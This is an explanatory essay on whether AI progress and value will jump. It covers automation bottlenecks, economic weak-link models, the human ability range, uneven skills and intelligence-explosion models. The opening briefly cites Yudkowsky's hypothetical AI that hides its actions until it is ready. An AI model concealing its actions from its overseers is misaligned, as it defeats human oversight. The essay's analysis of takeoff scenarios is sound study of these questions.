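AI Impacts considers the payoff-threshold argument weak. It would be surprised to learn that jumps in value are common, and even if they were, the argument would be only slightly stronger. Other technologies, such as boats and guns, have thresholds too, so proponents would still have to explain why AI should be especially prone to them.

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its actions meets this demand, since a boat or gun cannot choose to hold back until it is ready. But the example assumes that the AI has a reason to hide, and the jump would be more in what the AI does than in what it can do.

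A jump in AI's total economic value is harder to argue for, because AI can do so many kinds of work. Even if each job has a sharp threshold, the total rises in small steps when AI crosses the thresholds at different times, as a broad test score does when a model learns many skills separately. The total would jump only if many jobs shared a threshold and AI crossed it in all of them at about the same time. People who expect a jump have suggested two such thresholds, one when a job no longer needs a human at all and the other when AI overtakes humans.

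## The jump in value when AI can fully replace a worker

As long as a person must do some part of a job, that part limits how much gets done, however fast AI does the rest. When AI takes over the last part, the limit disappears, output leaps and the employer stops paying a wage. If AI reached this point in many jobs at about the same time, its value to the whole economy could leap too. The AI Impacts catalogue has no separate entry for this argument, but Christiano answers it in his essay's section on discontinuities at 100% automation.

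### The arithmetic of the last part

Suppose a job consists of many equally long tasks that a person does one after another. If AI does most of them instantly and the person does the remaining share s at the old speed, each job takes s times as long as before, so output is 1/s times the original. That is 10 times if the person keeps 10% of the tasks and 100 times if the person keeps 1%.

At zero the formula gives infinity, but in practice the AI's own speed sets a limit. If AI works k times as fast as a person, output is

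1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times the original. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows the result for an AI that works 1,000 times as fast as a person.

| Share of tasks left to the person | Output compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 0% | 1,000 |

Automating the first 90% of the job raises output about tenfold, and automating the last 10% raises it another hundredfold. But this is only a jump if the last 10% is automated all at once. If the person's share of the work halves every year, output doubles every year until the AI's own speed starts to limit it.

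Suppose the share gets stuck at 10% because the remaining tasks all need one skill that AI lacks. When AI acquires the skill, output rises a hundredfold in one step. If output had been doubling every year and the last improvement was a year earlier, the jump puts output almost six years ahead of trend. If it had been doubling every two years, the jump puts it about twelve years ahead, which AI Impacts would class as moderate.

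The value of the work would rise less than the amount of work done. Few clients need a hundred times as many contracts drafted, so the price of drafting one would fall.

### Is the last human really a bottleneck?

Christiano replies that people will be "modestly improving output" by the time they leave a process completely. An employer can remove the person while AI is still worse at the last part of the work, as soon as accepting AI's poorer result is better than waiting for the person.

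For example, suppose an AI and a human checker together complete 10 good jobs a day, while the AI alone completes 100 jobs of mixed quality. If bad jobs cost the employer nothing, it should drop the checker once 10% of the AI's jobs are good. At that point output is 10 good jobs a day either way, and it then climbs to 100 as the AI gets more reliable.

Value climbs much more steeply with reliability if mistakes do more harm. If each bad job does as much harm as 20 good ones do good, the AI alone is worth using only when almost 96% of its jobs are good. The net value of a day's work then rises from 10 at that threshold to 58 at 98% reliability and 100 at perfect reliability. Christiano's reply still holds at the switch, but much of the gain follows within a few percentage points of reliability.

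*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that when automation proceeds smoothly, firms hand a task to machines at the point where machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving faster than people do. This result fails if machines go from being unable to do a task to doing it cheaply, or if a law requiring a human to do the task is repealed after machines have become cheaper.

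Speed is also a problem for the view that people and AI can share a job until AI can do all of it. AI Impacts points out that new technology can usually assist people before it replaces them, but makes an exception for speed. A computer that reacts very quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster. On the other hand, the more a person slows the work down, the stronger the reason to remove the person early. One commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* cites Amdahl's law on this point and expects the benefit of combining people with AI to be negligible.

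Christiano disagreed in the same discussion. He accepted that full automation might have big advantages, but thought people and AI would clearly produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of this benefit, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would by itself guarantee a slow takeoff. By then he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own doubling test, from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that was for cases close to the boundary, and he put the really abrupt scenarios below 10%.

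In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky briefly dismisses Christiano's reply, saying it doesn't fit the way cars replaced horses or the way programs overtook people at Go. He also says the point isn't very relevant to his own view, which doesn't depend on workers being bottlenecks.

Cars and Go programs both show that a technology can skip the stage where the old worker still makes a modest contribution. Cars, for example, were not sold to be used with horses. But neither example shows a leap in output when the old worker was replaced. Early cars were expensive and unreliable, and they shared the roads with horses for decades. In Go, the human was never a bottleneck in a partly automated process, because a program either chooses the moves or it doesn't. Chess had a period when a strong player using a program could beat the program alone, as Christiano would expect.

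### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. In a weak-link model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the scarcest ones hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, write output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy follows a fixed recipe. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of all the others still gives finite output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because most studies find that capital and labour are hard to substitute.

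If AI does some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/h)^(σ/(1−σ))

where h is the share of total spending that goes to the remaining tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so even infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to output at σ = 0.5, and less at 0.3. Cognitive work that AI might do remotely accounts for roughly a third. Automating all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth.

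These gains are far smaller than the 1/s calculation suggests, mainly because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of other work fixed. The 1/s calculation assumes that a person who no longer has to do 90% of a job spends the whole day on the other 10%. An accountant can do this within accounting, but can't quickly become an electrician if the entire job disappears. In an economy where people once did all the tasks, automating 90% of them multiplies output by about 2.7 at σ = 0.3 if the freed workers do nothing, and by about 27 if they can all move to the remaining tasks.

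*Past Automation and Future A.I.* builds on earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They found that bottlenecks can restrain growth for a long time, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate the transition under three assumptions about the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

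If machines improve at the typical pace of American business since 1950, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth rates would be almost no help in predicting an explosion. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth still accelerates over decades, exceeding 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

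The history behind the simulation also looks gradual. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, while the economy grew at a fairly stable rate. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when. They call this a "heroic measurement", so the exact figures deserve little weight.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He adds that the risks may come sooner, because someone can do great damage by breaking a single link. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software might be able to hack a financial system.

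Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to differences in how seriously people take such bottlenecks. The date of full automation matters at least as much. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by then in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

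In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can keep rising as long as there are always harder tasks for people to move to. If those tasks run out, wages collapse once AI can do every task, because machines then compete with workers instead of complementing them. Wages may start falling before that point.

None of these models can show whether the last tasks will be automated together. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks lie along a smooth curve from easiest to hardest for machines, so in their model automation reaches them one after another. People who expect a jump would question that assumption, since a general AI might acquire one skill that lets it do all the remaining tasks.

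### When one bad part spoils the whole

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a stricter kind of dependence, which he named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when a product needs every step done well, its value depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together, so small improvements at each step compound.

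In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a job has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Splitting the day evenly gives an overall quality of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.04. A machine can do any of the tasks with quality *a*.

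- Handing over one task leaves half a day for each of the others, so the result is a/4. This is an improvement once a exceeds 0.15.
- Handing over a second gives a², an improvement once a exceeds 0.25.
- Handing over the third gives a³, an improvement only once a exceeds 1, when the machine is better than a person who does nothing else all day.

The argument for a jump is right that the last task is by far the hardest to automate. But quality doesn't jump when the worker leaves, because the machine has only just become as good. Employers also have a reason to switch before then, since they save a salary. With a machine of quality 0.9, removing the worker lowers the result from 0.81 to 0.73, which many employers would accept. The bigger change is that the number of jobs a firm can take on is now limited by its machines rather than its workers.

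Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating another. For example, a small office might pay its one receptionist $200 a day, while two AI tools that cost $50 a day apiece can each do one half of the job. Buying one tool saves nothing if the office still needs the receptionist all day. Replacing the receptionist with both tools saves $100 a day, so the office waits for the second tool and buys both together. A company with a hundred receptionists has no reason to wait, because the first tool lets it manage with fifty. Such jumps in automation by individual firms mostly average out across a large economy.

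Handing work back and forth between people and AI can have a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. A manual step in the middle splits a long chain in two, so automating that step can save more than the work in the step itself. In the model, productivity rises non-linearly as AI improves.

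### When adoption takes longer than progress

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a different version of the argument, based on the time it takes to put AI to use. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on like a new remote colleague. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work before weaker systems are useful, such as building software around them and changing how people work. If that takes longer than developing the drop-in worker, companies will miss out on most of the value of the weaker systems, and the economic gains could arrive rather suddenly.

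Suppose a company needs three years to reorganize around an AI that can do half of its office work. Two years into the project, a drop-in AI worker becomes available that can do all of it and takes three months to set up. The company goes from almost no benefit to full automation in those three months, even if AI improved smoothly throughout. Managers who expect this may never start the three-year project, which would make the jump in value larger.

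The writer Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory* argues that existing companies are so thoroughly organized around human workers that they must be rethought before they can exploit automation. It adds that a crisis can then suddenly increase the use of technology that already existed. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* argues that if better AI is also quicker to adopt, its impact will rise faster than its ability.

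Christiano answers that there will be intermediate AI systems, which take an intermediate time to deploy. This helps only if there is enough time to deploy them before full automation arrives. Davidson's middle estimate is that going from 20% automation to full automation would take about three years, but in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* he gave about a 25% chance that it would take less than a year and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. A three-year reorganization would pay off in the slower half of these cases but could easily come too late in the faster half.

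Adoption speeds also vary a lot. Programmers adopted coding assistants while these were still weak, and new companies can organize themselves around AI from the start. The jump in AI's economic value should therefore be largest in old organizations with complicated procedures, and it would occur without a jump in AI's ability.

Yudkowsky expects a much longer delay, and he attributes most of it to regulation and bureaucracy, which better technology doesn't remove. Flawless AI translation would not open borders to foreign workers, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly matter when approval takes so much longer. He argues that if governments wanted to double output, they could already allow more immigration and house building, and he expects them to forbid AI from building houses too. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI can bypass these obstacles.

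Regulation could keep a large rise in AI ability from showing up in output figures, though less so in lightly regulated fields such as programming and customer support. Christiano accepts a limited version of this point. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, refuse to let it speed up AI research and then change their minds.

### Separate tasks and whole projects

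Two tests released in autumn 2025 show how differently AI can perform on whole jobs and on separate tasks. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, covers separate tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering report. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At the release, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

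The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video animation and games. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index was released, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Newer models are far more capable, so these scores are useful for comparing the tests, not for judging what AI can do now.

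The contrast fits a last-part bottleneck. If a project consisted of five separate tasks and AI had a 48% chance of doing each one acceptably, it would complete about 2.5% of projects. At 90% per task, it would complete 59%. As in the 20-step task, the completion rate for whole projects could rise sharply while scores on individual tasks improved steadily.

But the tests differ in other ways that could explain the gap. The freelance projects involve much more visual and audio work, which AI was weak at then, and they are judged by a client's acceptance rather than by comparison with an expert. Neither test measures what the bottleneck calculation is about, which is how much a person and an AI produce together when the person does only what the AI can't. A project that the AI fails alone may need ten minutes of human correction or ten hours.

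Employment figures are even harder to interpret. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the remaining 10% and become much more productive. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that the job may instead get smaller, with fewer people doing it. The outcome depends partly on whether lower prices bring in enough new customers. A fall in white-collar employment could therefore mean that AI has replaced some workers completely, or that each remaining worker now does the unautomated part of several people's jobs.

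Wages don't resolve the ambiguity, because they can rise as employment falls if AI takes over routine tasks and leaves work that fewer people are qualified to do. If AI takes over the expert tasks instead, wages can fall as employment rises. Payroll records may show no change when a software engineer stops writing documentation and spends the time improving a product. Gans recommends recording how workers divide their time before and after a firm adopts AI, and how well they do the tasks that remain.

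## How wide the human range is, and uneven skills

AI's value might jump once it becomes slightly better than people, even if it can't do all of a worker's job. AI Impacts calls this the "human-competition threshold" argument. People run the world and do most of its intellectual work, so a system slightly worse than they are might be worth little and a slightly better one a great deal, even if human level is not a natural threshold. The argument also gives a reason to expect AI to differ from boats and guns, because a new technology rarely overtakes anything as widespread and important as people.

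AI Impacts considers the argument weak. People differ so much in skill that AI can't overtake all of them at once. AI will also be better at some of a worker's tasks and worse at others, so even a single worker isn't a sharp threshold unless somebody has to choose between the worker and the machine. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

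Suppose AI gains 10 points of ability a year. If workers range from 50 to 150 points, AI takes ten years to get from the worst of them to the best. If they range from 95 to 105, it takes one year. The share of workers it outperforms goes from none to all in that year, even though its ability is still rising at the same rate.

One might expect a sharper threshold in direct contests, where the winner can take everything. Chess ratings show why even these can be gradual. A player with a lead of d rating points should score a share of

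1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points in a match. In 2006 the best program had a rating of 2902 and the best human 2851, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). If the two scales are comparable, that lead of 51 points was worth 57% of the points in a match. By 2020 the best program was 676 points above the highest rating any human had ever reached, which was worth 98%.

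Repeated contests make the shift from losing to winning more abrupt as skill improves. A side with a 57% chance of winning each of 100 separate contests has about a 90% chance of winning most of them. A slight advantage could therefore decide a long struggle in business or war, but only if AI had that advantage in everything the struggle required.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that people overestimate the human range because they only deal with other humans. He drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the two humans side by side, and much more room to the right. He called the distance between the two humans "tiny, in the space of brain designs" because they have the same brain parts.

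Bostrom turned this into a claim about speed. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, he said that AI might need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot. It would pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

The scale looks right for some skills. Most adults can learn to drive in traffic, and no other primate comes close. Yudkowsky asked where one could find a nonhuman primate that drives with only ten times a human's accident rate (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

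Other skills vary enormously among people. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that in one year's Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst, even though all were able enough to work there.

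Neither kind of evidence is much help in estimating how long AI will take to cross the range. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Much of the variation among people may come from harmful mutations, which act like broken parts. AI Impacts notes that a brain-dead person can have nearly the same brain design as a healthy one, yet nobody would infer that an AI at the level of a brain-dead person is close to the level of a healthy one.

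A wide human range gives gradualists only partial support. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) imagines a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI took five years to reach 20 points, it would need another 45 years at the same pace to reach 200. But evolution went from chimpanzee level to Einstein in a very short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. A wider range would therefore take longer to cross at a steady pace, but it would also strengthen the case from human evolution that the pace won't stay steady.

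### How long AI took to cross the range

AI Impacts researchers have also estimated the crossing times directly.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | About 0 years | About 21 years (1998–2018) |
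| Image recognition | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

The dates are rough, but no reasonable correction would shorten these crossings from decades to moments. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses for the early programs because they did not play in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable. Its end point is a match in which the program Chinook drew six games against the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, uses a victory over a strong professional who was not the world's best.

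Image recognition went much faster. Programs had five guesses to name what was in a photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) sets the beginner level at 19% wrong, the median of five people, and the top level at 5.1% wrong, the score of one trained person. Programs got 15.3% wrong in 2012 and 4.5% wrong in 2015. Because so few people were tested, the true range could be wider.

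For medical images, by contrast, Johnson finds in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that the first program to detect this eye disease was just below expert level in 1996, but that programs didn't match experts until 2016. Johnson describes this gap as about ten years, though the dates are twenty years apart.

Board games are probably a poor guide to general intelligence. A beginner plays chess almost as badly as the rules allow, so there is hardly any distance below the human range to compare with the range itself. The choice of tasks also favours those where machines took a long time to cross the human range. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's post pointed out that people only stage contests against machines where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds one in arithmetic, where machines pulled ahead very quickly.

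Practice may explain much of the range too. A commenter on Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, argued that chess champions might differ from beginners mainly in training. If so, people with equal training could be much closer in skill, and a general AI might pass them much sooner.

Grace herself suggested that general AI might gain more from hardware than chess programs do. Each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 rating points to a chess program. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 points. At those rates, closing the 2,100-point gap between a beginner and the best human would take 35 to 70 doublings for a chess program but only seven for a system that scaled like a brain. The estimate extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of real human brain sizes, so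 it shows little more than that such gains are possible.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is a better test, because general-purpose language models have progressed through most of the human range, which includes some of the hardest thinking people do. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced a test of problems from school competitions. The best model they tried scored 6.9%. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in 2024. On this test, AI went from around the PhD student's level to the medallist's in a little over two years.

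The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, is much harder. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on its problems in 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 in 2025, and a model from the Chinese company RedNote got the first perfect score by an AI in July 2026, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). The best score therefore rose by seven points a year, which is the value of one problem. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores that year, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

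Four months later Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and a computer has checked every step. The achievement was partly human. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

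If the human range starts at the PhD student's 40%, AI crossed it in about four years, from mid-2022 to the perfect Olympiad score, or in nearly four and a half if the range ends with the Riemann hypothesis. That is less than a tenth of the time chess took, and about 6% of the seventy years since the first theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist of 1956. The crossing time depends a lot on the starting point. Yudkowsky has suggested that AI arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, which would shorten the crossing to about two years.

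In mathematics, AI spent most of its history below the human range, as Yudkowsky's scale implies, but it did not cross the range in moments. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long the crossing would take, while pointing out that it took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. If developers release a model every two months, they release 24 in four years. The human range in mathematics is therefore narrower than the board games suggested, but not narrow enough to meet AI Impacts' condition.

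Some people who still expect a quick crossing think language models were slowed by the way they learn. Imitating ordinary human writing takes a model to roughly human level within one training run. Examples of genius are much scarcer, so developers have to work for each further gain. An AI that did not learn by imitation might not slow down at the same point. In 2017, AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours of training. Other chess programs had been superhuman for a decade, so this didn't open a large gap between humans and machines. If the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects also learned from scratch, it could cross the human range in a single run. The size of the jump would depend on how good language models were by then.

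### What happens to the strengths AI can't use yet

A scale from idiot to Einstein only works if minds can be ranked along one dimension. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that forecasts of an exponential rise in intelligence depend on the same assumption. Real AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. AI Impacts considers a separate argument for a jump, which it calls "uneven skills", based on this fact.

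To replace a person at a task, a system must be good enough at everything the task requires. By the time it is, it will probably be far better than the person at some of those things. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough to drive everywhere might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. Similarly, the first AI that could replace people at most work would already be superhuman in many respects.

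AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare. It would reconsider if it had missed a trend of such jumps. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is one example, since planes were already much faster than ships by the time they could fly that far. That single case shows that jumps can happen this way, though it doesn't establish a trend.

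AI Impacts also replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before the machine replaces them. Self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation, because human drivers already use computers to find their way. It concedes that a machine's speed is harder for people to use, though they sometimes can. Automatic emergency braking uses a computer's quick reactions for one simple action and leaves the rest of the driving to the person. This works because braking can be separated from the rest of the job, and a long chain of reasoning is much harder to separate.

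The same unevenness can make AI pass human level more gradually and also lead to a jump later. Suppose AI reaches human level at skill A now, at skill B in four years and at skill C in ten, and that each skill doubles every two years after that. The table shows how good AI is, compared with a person, when it can first do each of three jobs.

| Job requires | AI can do it in | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
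|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Year 0 | 1× | – | – |
| A and B | Year 4 | 4× | 1× | – |
| A, B and C | Year 10 | 32× | 8× | 1× |

AI takes over these jobs across ten years, so it doesn't overtake people at a single moment. But by the time it takes over the last job, it has 32 times a person's ability at skill A. If workers in that job could use AI for skill A from the start, they have already had most of the benefit. If they couldn't, the job gets ten years of improvement in skill A at once, although its output may rise much less because the AI's skill C is still only at human level.

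Present AI is at least this uneven. General-purpose models can now help prove theorems that no one had been able to prove for over a century, but they often fail at controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models ten tasks to carry out with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Language models were not designed to control robots, and systems built for that may do better.

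So far, AI's uneven skills have mostly meant that it reaches human level at different times in different tasks. Mathematicians, for example, could use AI to prove theorems before it had mastered robotics. Grace expected this in 2015, because gradual gains in many skills at different times tend to average out. People in manual jobs can also use some of AI's strengths. A plumber can already ask a language model about an unfamiliar boiler, so a robot plumber that knew every manual would be a smaller jump than it sounds.

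A large jump is still possible if one weakness holds AI back in many jobs and then disappears. Poor control of a body is such a weakness, but fixing it would not transform manual work immediately, because companies would have to build the robots. Fixing a shared weakness in mental work, such as an inability to keep learning on the job, could bring a more sudden change. People would find it hard to benefit from AI's speed at such work until the weakness was fixed, and companies could then run the improved software within days on machines they already own.

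## The feedback loop of AI improving AI

AI research is mental work, so if AI eventually does it alone, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. This idea, known as an intelligence explosion, is at least sixty years old.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

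AI that improves AI might not produce runaway growth, because the gains could shrink with each generation. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The machines would keep improving but never get more than about 21% better than the first. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to answer this objection by proposing that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10% gain would then lead to another 10% gain, and the growth would compound.

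In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the size of these gains as an open question and described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each gain is so much harder than the last that progress soon stops. In a "combustion", gains compound steadily, as they do in the world economy, though perhaps faster. In an "explosion", gains come faster and faster.

Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion is that an AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own software, whereas people have made all their discoveries with essentially the same brains. They have never been able to use what they learned to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. In his example, if researchers who think at a constant speed double the speed of computer chips every 18 months, then researchers who run on those chips should need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for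 the third. Added together, the doubling times approach 36 months, when the speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe these numbers, but he thought progress would clearly be faster than with human researchers.

Yudkowsky also collected evidence that pointed in different directions. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a chess program's rating, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out. Human evolution points the other way, because it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and that people should model the causes instead of picking the curve they like best.

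Nick Bostrom proposed a simple framework the following year in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. If a system supplies its own optimization power and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives figures for Bostrom's example of such growth, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

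Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low partly because a new human-level AI could quickly read everything people have written, or move to much more hardware. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the chapter, objected that developers would have used such easy gains on the way to human level. AI Impacts makes a similar argument about extra hardware. Language models followed this pattern, as they were trained on much of the internet long before they could do research. The commenter added that one project's efforts would have to grow enough to rival the rest of the world's contribution to its progress, and that Bostrom gave no numbers to suggest this would happen.

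### Why most loops stay small

In the version that AI Impacts assessed, the loop begins once AI reaches human level at some tasks, such as AI development, which may be well before anyone recognizes it as human-level in general. AI Impacts concedes that the loop is not strictly a discontinuity. It also replies that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough, or far enough, to become a dominant force in the world. The possibility of a loop is therefore not enough to show that AI progress will jump.

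Chip design is a good example of a feedback loop that did not run away. Engineers can't design a chip with billions of transistors without computers, so computers have helped people make better computers for decades. But people still did much of the work, factories took years to build, and progress stayed roughly exponential.

AI Impacts would find the argument strong if someone gave a good reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or if quantitative models of its parts suggested very fast growth. One possible reason is that AI might eventually do all of the research, whereas computers did only part of chip design. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

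### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard way of describing this. Let A be the level of AI, for example how much useful work it does on a fixed amount of hardware, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × R^a

where the growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps: doubling R makes progress 2^a times as fast. The exponent b measures how much harder improvement gets: doubling A makes the next doubling take 2^b times as long for the same effort.

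While people do the research, R grows only as fast as developers can hire and equip them. If AI does all the research, and AI that is twice as good does twice as much, then R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), and each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| a | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
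|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.15 times | 42 months | 242 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 70 months | 93 months |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 times | 17 hours | 24 months | 24 months |

In the first case, the feedback loop exists, but progress still slows down because the difficulty grows faster than the AI's contribution. AI keeps improving without limit, so this is milder than Yudkowsky's fizzle. If a equals b, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential, as in his combustion. The other two cases are explosions, though one takes almost four times as long as the other.

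How the doubling time changes depends only on the difference between a and b. Bostrom's constant recalcitrance corresponds to a = 1 and b = 1. His falling recalcitrance corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the same halving as the third case. Setting b = 0 assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last.

### Why the infinity is not real

The model's level of AI becomes infinite at 24 months because each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. The model has no minimum doubling time and no upper limit on A. In the third case, the twentieth doubling would take one minute, and nobody could train and test a new AI system that fast.

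Thorstad gives an example of such a forecast failing. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Physical limits would eventually stop AI too, but they may be far away. Yudkowsky notes that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation gives off about a million times the theoretical minimum heat at room temperature. He concludes that a mind could run at least a million times as fast as ours (about twenty doublings) without exotic hardware.

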